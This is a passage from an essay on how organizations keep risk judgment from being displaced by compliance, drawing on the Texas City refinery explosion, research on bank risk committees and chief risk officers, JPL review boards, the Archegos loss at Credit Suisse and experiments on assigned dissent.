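# Organizational designs that keep risk judgment alive alongside compliance

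## What is lost when compliance takes the place of risk judgment?

Refineries, airlines and banks can kill people or lose very large sums of money, and they control those dangers through compliance and risk judgment. Compliance means meeting stated requirements and being able to show it, for example by giving an inspector a current procedure, a signed form or a record of a test done on time. Risk judgment means deciding how likely and how bad a harm is, and whether to accept it, when no rule settles the question. An engineer who wonders whether a tower could overfill in a way the manual doesn't cover is exercising risk judgment, as is a bank director who decides that a profitable trade could lose too much in a bad year.

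An organization needs both compliance and risk judgment. Rules pass on the lessons of past accidents to people who were not there, let outsiders check whether people follow them, and still apply when a manager is tired or behind schedule. People who judge every case afresh can talk themselves into almost anything. But people write rules with particular dangers in mind, and plants age, staff leave and products change, so someone has to think about what the rules leave out.

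Compliance tends to displace risk judgment. An organization can then have its paperwork in order while its tail risk, the risk of rare and very large losses, keeps growing. Banks and safety-critical industries have tried five designs to prevent this: independent challenge, supervisory review of outcomes, written arguments for safety, protected dissent and rotating reviewers.

### Who handles risk, at banks and at AI developers

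Many large organizations use the three lines model. Business units, the first line, own the risks they take. A separate risk and compliance function, the second line, advises, monitors and challenges them. Internal audit, the third line, checks both and reports to the board. The model dates from 2013, and the Institute of Internal Auditors revised it in July 2026. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the institute kept the core structure and wrote more about accountability, independence and coordination. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, considers the new wording an improvement but questions whether it still separates people who check decisions from people who help to make them. The model does not specify how second-line staff should divide their time between compliance and risk judgment.

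Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold. For instance, a company might commit to stronger security once a model can help someone make biological weapons. Running the promised tests on time is compliance, but deciding whether an ambiguous result meets the threshold takes risk judgment, as does noticing a danger that the framework leaves out. The industry is young and has had few accidents to base rules on, so safety there probably depends more on judgment than it does in a refinery.

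### How compliance crowds out judgment

A safety engineer with one free afternoon can finish an overdue hazard review or walk around the unit and ask herself what the review missed. Finishing the review gives the plant a dated document that an auditor can find years later, but if she walks the unit and correctly concludes that all is well, she has nothing to file.

That difference in proof matters because it affects who gets blamed. After an accident, superiors, lawyers and investigators compare the record with the list of requirements. They can trace a missing signature to a particular person, but if nobody thought of a danger, either no one was responsible for it or so many people were that no single person answers for it. A sensible employee therefore does the listed task first, even if she isn't cynical.

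Compliance also uses up the time available for judging risk. Each incident and each new regulation adds tasks, and few people have a reason to remove any. These tasks fall to the specialists who know the equipment well enough to notice something odd. Bank risk committees are in much the same position when regulation fills their agendas. Meanwhile, senior managers see completion rates rise and ask fewer questions.

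In *The risk management of nothing*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (2009) drew on the 2008 financial crisis to criticize enterprise risk management, the practice of handling all of a company's risks within one framework. The practice promises a view of the whole organization instead of separate departments each watching their own risks, as the blog Eight to Late (2012) summarizes it. Power argued that it had preserved boundaries, following the "logic of the audit trail" without confronting how risks connect. He also blamed a narrow idea of "risk appetite", the amount of risk an organization is willing to bear. He thought boards and regulators should understand it as the result of a continuing process that involves values as much as metrics. Power concluded that the security the practice offered was at best good for certain states of the world and at worst an illusion, the "nothing"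 of the title. He saw a possible model for repair in business continuity management, the planning firms do to keep working through a disruption.

This essay relies on argument rather than measurement, and Power does not treat the outcome as inevitable. Power's later *Artefacts of risk management* describes staff who sometimes resist the demand for auditable work and sometimes give in to it. If staff can resist, the way an organization arranges the work could make a difference.

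Two safety researchers, Andrew Rae and David Provan, drew a related distinction for industrial safety. "Safety work" is activity whose main purpose is managing safety: audits, training sessions, meetings, forms. The "safety of work" is the outcome, people not getting hurt. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that safety work is mainly a performance and only partly a means to that outcome. They do not call it useless. Their point is that organizations often do it for other purposes, and that anyone who wants to understand it has to look at those purposes too. They sort it into four kinds:

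- social: affirming that the organization values safety
- demonstrated: proving safety to outsiders
- administrative: setting and following rules
- physical: changing the workplace itself

Field observation gives the idea some support. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on the social, demonstrated and administrative kinds of safety work and had trouble getting physical changes made. Many could not say what their current task was meant to achieve, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. An ethnography can show how people spend their time, but not how many injuries they would have prevented by spending it differently. The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* rejects the fourfold division, arguing that safety means helping people tackle risk and that none of the four kinds describes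 this. The objection has some force, because risk judgment has no obvious place among the four.

### Texas City, 2005

BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, is an unusually well-documented case. Investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews for *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). At the agency's urging, BP also set up an outside panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker (the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007, or Baker Panel) to examine safety management at all five of its American refineries.

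On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a distillation tower after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a backup alarm did not sound. Liquid poured through the relief valves into an old disposal drum, shot out of its open stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, the nearest 121 feet from the drum, and injured 180 other people.

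Refinery specialists separate personal safety, which concerns falls, burns and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns keeping dangerous material and energy inside the equipment. BP managed safety by personal injury rates. In July 2004, managers at its Texas City refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate to BP's visiting head of refining and marketing. Leaks and other losses of containment, however, had risen from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003, and reached 607 in 2004, by the Baker Panel's count. BP's total of overdue equipment inspections at the site, which has gaps in the early data, fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,641 in 2003, then rose to 1,788 in 2004. Three people died in accidents at the refinery in 2004, and BP's formula for the injury rate gave a death the same weight as any other injury. A BP safety vice president told the Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered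 intervening at Texas City but held back because the injury rates had improved. Federal workplace inspectors also concentrated on sites with high injury rates, so they paid less attention to Texas City. After the explosion they found 301 willful violations there.

Compliance had crowded out risk judgment at the site. Staff had ticked off the placement of the trailers without any significant hazard analysis. They had also ticked off overfilling of the tower as not a credible scenario, although the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups over the previous five years. Blame and lack of time also contributed. The site responded to its troubles in 2004 with programs called "Compliance Delivery" and "Just Culture", which disciplined workers for willful rule-breaking. Its business plan for 2005 warned that people were not reporting every incident because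 they feared the consequences. The Baker Panel described an "initiative overload" from corporate headquarters that may have undermined process safety. One initiative, a driving standard of limited use to a refinery, competed for the same scarce resources as everything else.

The refinery was not compliant. Operators departed from the written startup procedure, and managers skipped a required safety review that would have cleared nonessential people from the area, so following the existing rules might have saved lives. BP's leaders had drawn roughly that lesson a year earlier, when internal auditors reported four common weaknesses across 35 business units and the head of refining and marketing chose to concentrate on compliance. But in September 2004, hot water and steam burned three workers at the site, two of them fatally, as they opened a pipe. The site's leader said that they had locked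 out the pump by the established procedure and broken no work rule. A check valve had hidden the pressure behind it, and the layout gave them no way to test for it.

The other complication is that people at Texas City judged the risk well. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 found exceptional fear of a catastrophe among those closest to the equipment, who thought managers worried too much about seat belts. The business plan of March 15, 2005 included a warning that someone would likely be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. Two days later the site's leader told supervisors that the year's safety performance "may be the best ever". People at the refinery could still see the danger, but their warnings were not enough to change the budget, the schedule or the startup.

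Later reforms included better measurement. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* records that the industry adopted a standard for process safety indicators in 2010. Of the agency's 26 recommendations, 25 are closed, and the open one asks the federal workplace regulator to require a safety review of mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts. Better indicators help, but they still direct attention to whatever managers count. After BP dropped the completion of process safety tasks from its bonus formula in 2003, the site's completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004.

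### Five designs

Each of the five designs changes a different part of this arrangement. *Independent challenge* changes who judges a decision. The reviewers do not report to the people who want it approved, and they can delay or change it. BP had moved away from independent challenge when it disbanded the central process safety group it acquired with Amoco, the refinery's former owner. A similar but cheaper design is *assigned opposition*, in which someone is given the role of arguing against a plan, whatever they believe.

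*Supervisory review* is examination by an outside authority with power over the organization. It can change what reviewers examine when it is outcome-focused, meaning that supervisors ask whether the organization actually controls the risk as well as whether procedures exist and staff follow them. A *safety case* requires people to write a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At Texas City, where an engineer had only had to tick a box, a safety case would have required an explanation of why the tower could not overfill, written with the startup records to hand. Writing a safety case does not guarantee safety, since Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft that had one on file.

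*Protected dissent* gives people a way to object or report a danger, requires that they get an answer, and bans retaliation. *Rotation* limits how long a reviewer stays with the same people and equipment, in the hope that a newcomer will question what a veteran has stopped noticing. The Texas City refinery, which had nine plant managers between 1997 and the inquiry, hints at a drawback of such turnover. Reviewers, like managers, take their knowledge of a site with them when they leave.

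### What counts as evidence

Research on these designs varies considerably in strength, and safety research as a whole includes few tests. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) called their field stagnant for lack of empirical progress.

Randomized trials rank highest as evidence because researchers assign people or organizations to a design by lot, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from the design. However, disasters are too rare to count in a trial, so researchers usually have to measure a substitute, such as errors caught or problems reported, often in short tasks with little at stake. Natural experiments rank second. In these, a change in the law or a quirk of scheduling exposes some organizations to a design but not similar ones. Natural experiments take place in real firms with real money, and they are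 convincing to the extent that exposure was unrelated to how risky each firm already was.

Correlations are weaker evidence. If banks with powerful risk officers lose less in a crisis, the officers may have reduced the losses, or cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. Statistical controls reduce this uncertainty but don't eliminate it.

Accident inquiries are the weakest evidence that an organizational design works, although they are the best source on how one fails. Investigators can follow a single warning from desk to desk, which no trial of a design allows. But they start from a disaster, already knowing which of many warnings came true, and they seldom look at organizations that had the same faults and no accident. The Baker Panel is a partial exception, because it found complacency and tolerance of serious deviations at all five BP refineries, even though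 only Texas City had suffered a disastrous explosion.

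## Does an independent risk function make an organization safer?

Most of the evidence on independent challenge comes from banks. They have employed risk managers for decades, American banks disclose a good deal about how they organize them, and researchers can compare banks' losses and share prices. The findings conflict, partly because researchers have counted different things as an independent risk function.

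### How a bank builds independent challenge

Suppose a hedge fund wants to borrow more than a bank's limit for one client. The trading desk wants to agree because it earns fees now, while any loss may come years later, after the bank has paid bonuses. Someone who has no share in those fees needs to be able to refuse. In a large bank, that person usually works for the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk across the whole bank.

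Whether the refusal holds depends a lot on whom the risk manager reports to. The head of a trading desk can overrule a risk manager who reports to them. Banks therefore have risk staff report to the chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive and often also to the board's risk committee, a small group of directors who oversee how the bank manages risk. Access to the board also matters because a chief risk officer who can meet those directors without the chief executive can tell them if the chief executive is the problem.

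A risk officer's bonus shouldn't depend on trading profits, because that would give her a reason to let trades through. Her salary matters too, because colleagues see it as a sign of her importance, and a trader who earns ten times as much may ignore her. To be more than an adviser, she also needs the power to stop a transaction, or at least to delay it until someone more senior takes responsibility for overruling her.

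Outsiders can't fully restrain a bank's risk-taking. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) points out that deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue leave a bank's creditors with little reason to monitor it. Investors struggle to tell a skilled trader from one who is collecting payment for a tail risk that hasn't materialized yet. An insider can't restrain risk-taking without power either. The paper mentions David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to warn senior managers about risky home loans but could not restrain them.

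American regulators have described what a reviewer in that position needs. They did so in guidance on a narrower subject, the mathematical models that banks use to set prices, approve loans and estimate losses. In the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, the central bank and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked for "effective challenge". By this they meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. They named three conditions:

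- incentives, which are stronger when the challengers are separate from the people who build the model, and when pay and company culture reward them for finding fault
- competence, meaning enough technical skill to analyze the model
- influence, which comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank and the support of senior managers

Each of these is of little use without the other two. Nobody acts on a skilled reviewer's memos if the reviewer lacks influence, and a powerful reviewer who lacks skill stops the wrong things. The regulators also noticed that people who use a model are poor at challenging it, because they seldom object to errors that benefit them.

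On April 17, 2026, the federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept effective challenge and much the same conditions for it: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. However, they dropped pay from the definition. The regulators also say that the quality of a review depends on its rigor rather than on how the bank arranges its risk function, which gives banks more room to place reviewers near the people they review. They aimed the guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and promised not to criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They left out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and they have no authority over the review bodies that AI developers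 have set up for themselves.

### The Risk Management Index

Neither version of the guidance came with evidence that effective challenge reduces losses. The most favorable evidence comes from Ellul and Yerramilli, two finance professors who set out to measure how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. They read the annual reports and shareholder filings of 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they recorded six things:

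- whether the company had a chief risk officer, or someone with an equivalent job
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average one

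They combined the six into a single Risk Management Index by principal component analysis, which weights overlapping measures so that one score captures as much of their variation as possible. This meant they didn't have to choose the weights themselves. Where a company's risk officer earned too little to appear in the published pay figures, they assumed a salary just below that of the fifth-best-paid executive. This assumption probably overstated the standing of weak risk officers and so made a link with risk harder to find.

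Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average loss on a company's shares over their worst 5 percent of trading days each year. The typical loss was 4.7 percent. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. Across companies, an increase of one standard deviation in the index (about 0.28 points, against an average of 0.6) was associated with 5.4 percent lower tail risk. Within the same company over time, it was associated with 13.2 percent lower tail risk. For a typical loss of 4.7 percent, these differences equal about 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points.

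The index also predicted how banks fared in 2007 and 2008. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6 percent lower tail risk during it, along with higher profits and share returns. They also had lower levels of bad loans, meaning loans at least 90 days overdue or on which the bank had stopped counting interest. The estimate implies that banks scoring 0.28 points higher on the index had bad loans lower by about half a percent of total assets, a large difference given that bad loans averaged 0.8 percent of assets over the whole period. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of the crisis results, because comparing banks at one moment can't account for every difference between them.

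Some individual scores fit the pattern, but others fit less well. Corus Bankshares had the lowest score before the crisis, 0.14, and its bank failed in 2009. Wachovia scored 0.83, above the average of about 0.67 for those years, and had to sell itself to Wells Fargo after nearly collapsing. JPMorgan Chase had one of the highest scores, 1.18, and came through the crisis well, but in 2012 it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in London. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) noted that JPMorgan had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer at the time.

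The correlation may arise because careful banks score well on the index. Comparing each bank with itself removes any difference that stays fixed, such as a long-standing culture of caution. It doesn't remove changes in a bank's attitude to risk, as when a new chief executive cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for something that would raise a bank's index without reflecting the bank's own preferences, and chose the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. Banks whose peers had strengthened their risk functions more had higher scores in later years, and the part of the score explained by the peers' rise was still associated with lower tail risk. However, the result was barely statistically significant at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and banks of similar size may have shared other changes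 in those years, when Congress had just let them into new lines of business. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole association.

### What happened when Congress required risk committees

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking law prompted by the crisis, offered a better test because it forced some banks to adopt a risk function they had not chosen. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a board risk committee by July 2015. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer by January 2015.

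Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, treated the Dodd-Frank Act as a natural experiment. They describe the method in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Using data from 2005 to 2018, they compared banks that lacked a committee or a risk officer when the law passed with large banks that already had one. Both groups were subject to the rest of Dodd-Frank, so if committees reduce risk, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to create them. The researchers excluded the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance because a bank might have been partway through the change.

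They also compared banks on either side of the $10 billion line, using those with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion. A bank just above the line should resemble one just below it, except that the law required only the larger one to have a committee. Too few banks were near the $50 billion line to make the same comparison for chief risk officers.

Their main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. They also measured tail risk, the estimated chance of default, the use of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) and the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. They ran 120 tests. The committee or risk officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 percent of them, significantly higher risk in 14 percent, and no significant difference in 83 percent. Chance alone would produce a few favorable results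 among so many tests, so the 3 percent does not support the mandate. The 14 percent is weak evidence that the mandate is harmful, because the tests overlap heavily.

In an early version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), Balasubramanyan and colleagues found strong evidence that banks became less risky after the law passed in 2010, but they could not attribute the change to the committees or the risk officers. Higher capital requirements and annual stress tests, in which regulators check whether a bank could survive a severe recession, took effect over the same years and are more likely causes.

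The evidence is limited on tail risk in particular, because the United States had no banking crisis between the mandate and 2018. A committee that would have protected its bank in a year like 2008 had little chance to show it, at least in bad-loan figures.

### Chosen committees and required ones

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, by Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, helps make sense of these results. It follows listed American banks from 2003 to 2018 and separates those that set up a risk committee before 2010, presumably because they wanted one, from those that did so in 2010 or later, when the law was on its way or in force. Among banks with more than $10 billion in assets, only 20 percent had a risk committee in 2003, but more than 90 percent had one from 2014 on.

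In 2006, 24 of the 61 sampled banks above the $10 billion threshold had a risk committee. During the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, those 24 did no better than the others on share price swings, tail risk, bad loans or share returns, and they earned somewhat lower returns on their assets. With so few banks, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, having a committee evidently did not protect a bank the way a high score on the Risk Management Index seemed to.

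Over the full period, Stulz and colleagues found no fall in risk at the banks that adopted a committee under the mandate. Banks that had adopted one voluntarily had lower tail risk afterward, although their share prices moved more from day to day and their shares returned less. The researchers don't regard the larger price movements as a failure, because a board that understands its risks better with the help of a good committee may reasonably decide to take more of them. They think a committee should prevent the bank from taking risks that bring too little return.

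They therefore also looked at the expertise of committee members. They counted members as experts if they had served on another firm's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or held a business degree or a master's in finance. Among banks that had chosen to have a committee, those with more experts on it had fewer bad loans. Going from no experts to half the members was associated with a drop in bad loans equal to 0.25 percent of assets, compared with a 2006 average of 0.5 percent at banks with committees. More expertise was also associated with a higher Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of how much return investors receive for the risk they bear. On committees set up under the mandate, expertise was associated with neither benefit. Banks with more expertise on these committees had higher loan losses, but also higher profits.

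In 2017 one of the researchers also interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 19 financial firms, 14 of them banks. One bank chair compared the audit committee to a driver looking in the rearview mirror and the risk committee to one looking through the windshield for hazards. But the chairs estimated that regulatory matters took up an average of 54 percent of their committees' meeting time. Much of that time went to responding to the last inspection or preparing for the next one, and at some banks to stress tests. Several chairs described meeting privately with regulators to learn what the regulators wanted the committee to look at.

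Compliance is thus crowding out judgment in a body that Congress created to exercise judgment. The extent of the harm is less certain. Stulz and colleagues had two AI language models classify the bank transcripts, and by the models' average count, 82 percent of the chairs who gave a clear answer found the required tasks time-consuming. The two models produced different estimates of the share of committees that still had enough time for new or developing risks, 38 percent and 75 percent. In the researchers' own reading, the burden varied widely and was heaviest for banks subject to stress tests.

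The chairs seemed to do more than approve whatever management proposed. They dealt directly with the chief risk officer, often without the chief executive, and none whose board had set up a risk committee because of the law would have returned the work to the audit committee. But they rated how often the committee disagreed with management over risk policy at an average of 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. That could mean that managers brought sensible proposals, having discussed them with the chair beforehand, or that the committees seldom challenged anything. Fourteen people's accounts of their own work aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

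Part of the problem may be what the mandate requires. Wishnick (2026), in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, found that the Federal Reserve implemented it mostly through procedures: committees must review policies, receive reports from the chief risk officer and keep records of their decisions. Except for liquidity risk, the danger that a bank runs out of cash, the rules do not tell committees to aim at keeping the bank sound. Wishnick also read the risk committee charters of the 16 largest banks the Federal Reserve supervises, and 10 did not mention safety, soundness or financial stability.

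Wishnick's deeper objection is that directors on these committees can be independent of the managers and still answer to shareholders, who keep the gains from a bank's gambles and leave some of the losses to the deposit insurance fund and the public. Rational shareholders want more risk than is good for everyone else, especially when the bank is close to failing and they have little left to lose. At Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, a risk committee set up under the mandate tolerated breaches of internal limits and approved transactions that increased the bank's exposure to rising interest rates.

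### Why the studies disagree

Selection explains some of the disagreement. Ellul and Yerramilli examined how banks responded to the 1998 Russian debt crisis, which hurt some of them badly. The banks with the highest tail risk that year had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them any more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly rigid and shapes both the risks it takes and the risk function it builds. If so, part of the index's apparent effect comes from the attitude, and a law that imposes the risk function without changing the attitude will reduce risk less than the index suggests.

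Selection can also hide a benefit. According to Stulz and colleagues, the banks most likely to have a risk committee before the mandate were large, complex and thinly capitalized, so they faced more risk to begin with. They did no worse than other banks in the crisis, and their committees might be part of the reason. The researchers adjusted for size, complexity and capital, but such adjustments are never perfect.

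Expertise explains less than it first appears to, since knowledgeable directors did not help on the required committees. Perhaps experts help only where the board wanted their advice. The measure of expertise is also crude, counting a decades-old business degree the same as years of running a bank's treasury. The index study gives expertise some support. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the index into its parts, the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans of the crisis years were associated mainly with experienced, active board committees, while the chief risk officer's relative pay mattered more for profits. Across all companies and years, 69 percent of risk committees had no independent director with a background in finance.

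The difference between having a risk function and having an influential one probably explains the most. By 2006, 96 percent of the companies in the index study had a chief risk officer, but only 57 percent made that person an executive officer, and 30 percent paid that person enough to be among the five highest paid. Differences in the index just before the crisis therefore came almost entirely from rank, pay and the board committee's activity. A law can more easily require a bank to appoint a risk officer or form a committee than require the chief executive to listen to them.

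This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has proved it. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, using relative pay and committee quality in place of the whole index, and found no significant link between either measure and tail risk. Nobody has recorded how often a bank's risk officers stopped a transaction, which would measure their influence directly. No regulator has raised the standing of risk officers at some banks and not others in a way that would allow a fair test.

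### Expert reviewers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which builds planetary spacecraft for NASA, is an example of an organization whose risk function has both expertise and power. Nobody can repair a Mars lander after launch, and a mission often depends on parts that no one has flown before, so past rules are of limited use. In *Managing Risks* (2012), Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes, who study management control, described how the laboratory handles this.

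Each project there has a risk review board of independent technical experts. The board meets once or twice a year, and its head meets the project leader every quarter. At the board meetings, the experts challenge the project team's design, its estimates of what could go wrong and its plans for dealing with it. They partly play devil's advocate, but they are engineers who can recognize a bad valve design, and their criticism is sincere. Kaplan and Mikes thought this counteracted the overconfidence of people who had spent years on one machine, and made the team think in advance about how to defend each choice.

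The board also decides how much of a project's budget and schedule the team must hold in reserve for each component, depending on how new the component is. A part adapted from an earlier mission might need a reserve of 10 to 20 percent, and something entirely new might need 50 to 75 percent. The laboratory has postponed or canceled projects that could not fund the reserves. A project therefore has to budget for the risks the board identifies, even if its leader disagrees.

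By SR 11-7's criteria, the boards have competence and influence, and their members have reasonable incentives because they do not work on the project. However, Kaplan and Mikes only describe the boards, without comparing missions that had them with missions that didn't. The boards also suit work that moves slowly. A spacecraft design changes little between quarterly meetings, but a trader can change a bank's exposure in an afternoon. For banks, Kaplan and Mikes recommended placing risk managers inside the business, where they can watch positions every day, but warned that they may start to side with the dealmakers they work with.

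### Archegos

Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank since taken over by its rival UBS, had much the same problem. Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, owned Archegos Capital Management, a family office (a firm that invests one rich family's money). Archegos made enormous bets on a few companies' shares, mostly through swaps, contracts with banks that gave it the gains and losses on shares it had not bought. In March 2021 the share prices fell, Archegos could not provide the extra collateral its banks demanded, and Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion.

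Credit Suisse's board commissioned an outside inquiry from the law firm Paul, Weiss and published it as the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The investigators held more than 80 interviews and collected more than 10 million documents, according to Finadium's *Credit Suisse Group publishes the report of the independent external investigation*. They found no fraud. They also did not think the bank lacked the necessary controls, according to Paul, Weiss' *Credit Suisse Publishes Independent Review of Archegos Losses*. The bank had many controls, and Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists a risk team within the business that served hedge funds, separate units for credit risk and counterparty risk (the danger that a client or trading partner fails to pay), and a committee to oversee the largest such exposures.

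The controls also detected the danger. Archegos repeatedly exceeded its risk limits through late 2020 and early 2021. The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse* quotes the investigators' description of "large, persistent limit breaches". The investigators concluded that both the business and the risk function failed to heed these breaches, although some individuals had raised concerns. The oversight committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 but not again until March 2021, the month of the default.

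One of those individuals was a risk analyst who covered Archegos. *Key points of Credit Suisse Archegos postmortem* recounts that around September 2020 the analyst told his supervisor that Prime Services Risk, the New York team watching the client, was too thinly staffed to rely on. The supervisor agreed that the team was not managing the risk adequately. When they followed up, the team told them it was making progress, but the breaches kept growing.

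Despite its name, Prime Services Risk was a first-line function inside the business division that earned money from Archegos, as Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority noted in its *Final Notice from PRA to Credit Suisse*. The analyst and his supervisor were competent enough to recognize the problem, and the bank had committees to which someone could have taken it, but in practice they could only ask the business about its progress.

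Archegos put up a fixed amount of collateral when it entered into a swap with Credit Suisse, so as its positions grew in value, the collateral covered less of them. In August 2020 the bank's software engineers proposed a partial remedy, a change that would have let the bank raise the requirement over time. According to *Archegos report details margin failings at Credit Suisse*, the change would have cost only $150,000, and nobody approved it. In February 2021 the bank asked Archegos for $750 million in additional collateral and accepted $500 million. Before the default, the bank also handed back $2.4 billion in collateral, as BNN Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos* reports.

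After the Archegos loss, Credit Suisse removed nine executives, recovered about $70 million in pay and punished 23 people in all. Its American operations had the kind of risk committee that Dodd-Frank requires, and Wishnick counts the loss among that committee's failures. A project at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory did not go ahead if it could not fund its reserve, whereas Credit Suisse let a client over its limit keep trading while the staff discussed it, until the client defaulted.

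## Can disagreement be assigned to someone?

The review boards at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory take senior engineers away from other work and can delay a mission. Assigning someone to disagree takes much less time. A manager who thinks everyone in the room is agreeing too easily can tell one of them to argue the other side and hear the argument the same afternoon. The method is easy to use because the person chosen needn't have any doubts about the plan, but this is also its main weakness.

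### Three forms

A *devil's advocate* is a person or small group assigned to argue against a proposal. The rest of the group first states its recommendation and assumptions. The advocate then criticizes both, but doesn't have to offer a better proposal. The group revises its plan, and the advocate can criticize the new version. In a related method, *dialectical inquiry*, the critics must also build a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and the group debates the two plans.

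A *red team* reviews a plan from outside the group that wrote it. (In computer security, the name usually means people who attack a system to find its weak points.) Before approving the plan, a sponsor gives the team a draft. The team works out what would have to be true for the plan to succeed, looks for ways an adversary or bad luck could upset it, and reports to the sponsor, who decides what to change.

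The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the *premortem*, in which the whole group acts as critic. As Klein (2007) explains in *Performing a Project Premortem*, the leader describes the plan and asks the team to assume that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down, alone, reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all, and the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. In a guide for the research organization MITRE, McDermott (2023) adds that the leader should reject vague answers such as "budget" and finish by asking what each person can do to make a fiasco less likely.

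The forms overlap. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, recall a red team that Miller led from 2002 to 2007, which used premortems to review strategies and concepts for the Pentagon. They write that the team and its sponsors learned something new in each of a couple dozen reviews. However, Miller is recalling his own team's work, and learning something new is a low standard for success.

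### Arguing compared with agreeing

In a laboratory study published in 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups make strategic decisions by devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which members discussed the problem until they agreed. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their decisions, which might matter to a manager who needs the same people to carry out the plan.

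Argument probably helps because it draws out what people already know. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either form of argument did better than their average member, whereas consensus groups did not. Both forms also beat consensus when Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) tested them on fast-rising middle managers rather than students, in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*.

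Charles Schwenk combined the results of separate experiments on this question in a 1990 meta-analysis. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it as finding that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. It is less clear whether the critics should also have to produce a rival plan. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but they took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with a business game in which dialectical inquiry came out ahead and players also liked it best.

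These experiments show that, on invented problems with little at stake, assigned opposition works better than no opposition. They don't compare it with opposition from a colleague who really thinks the plan is wrong.

### Role-played and sincere dissent

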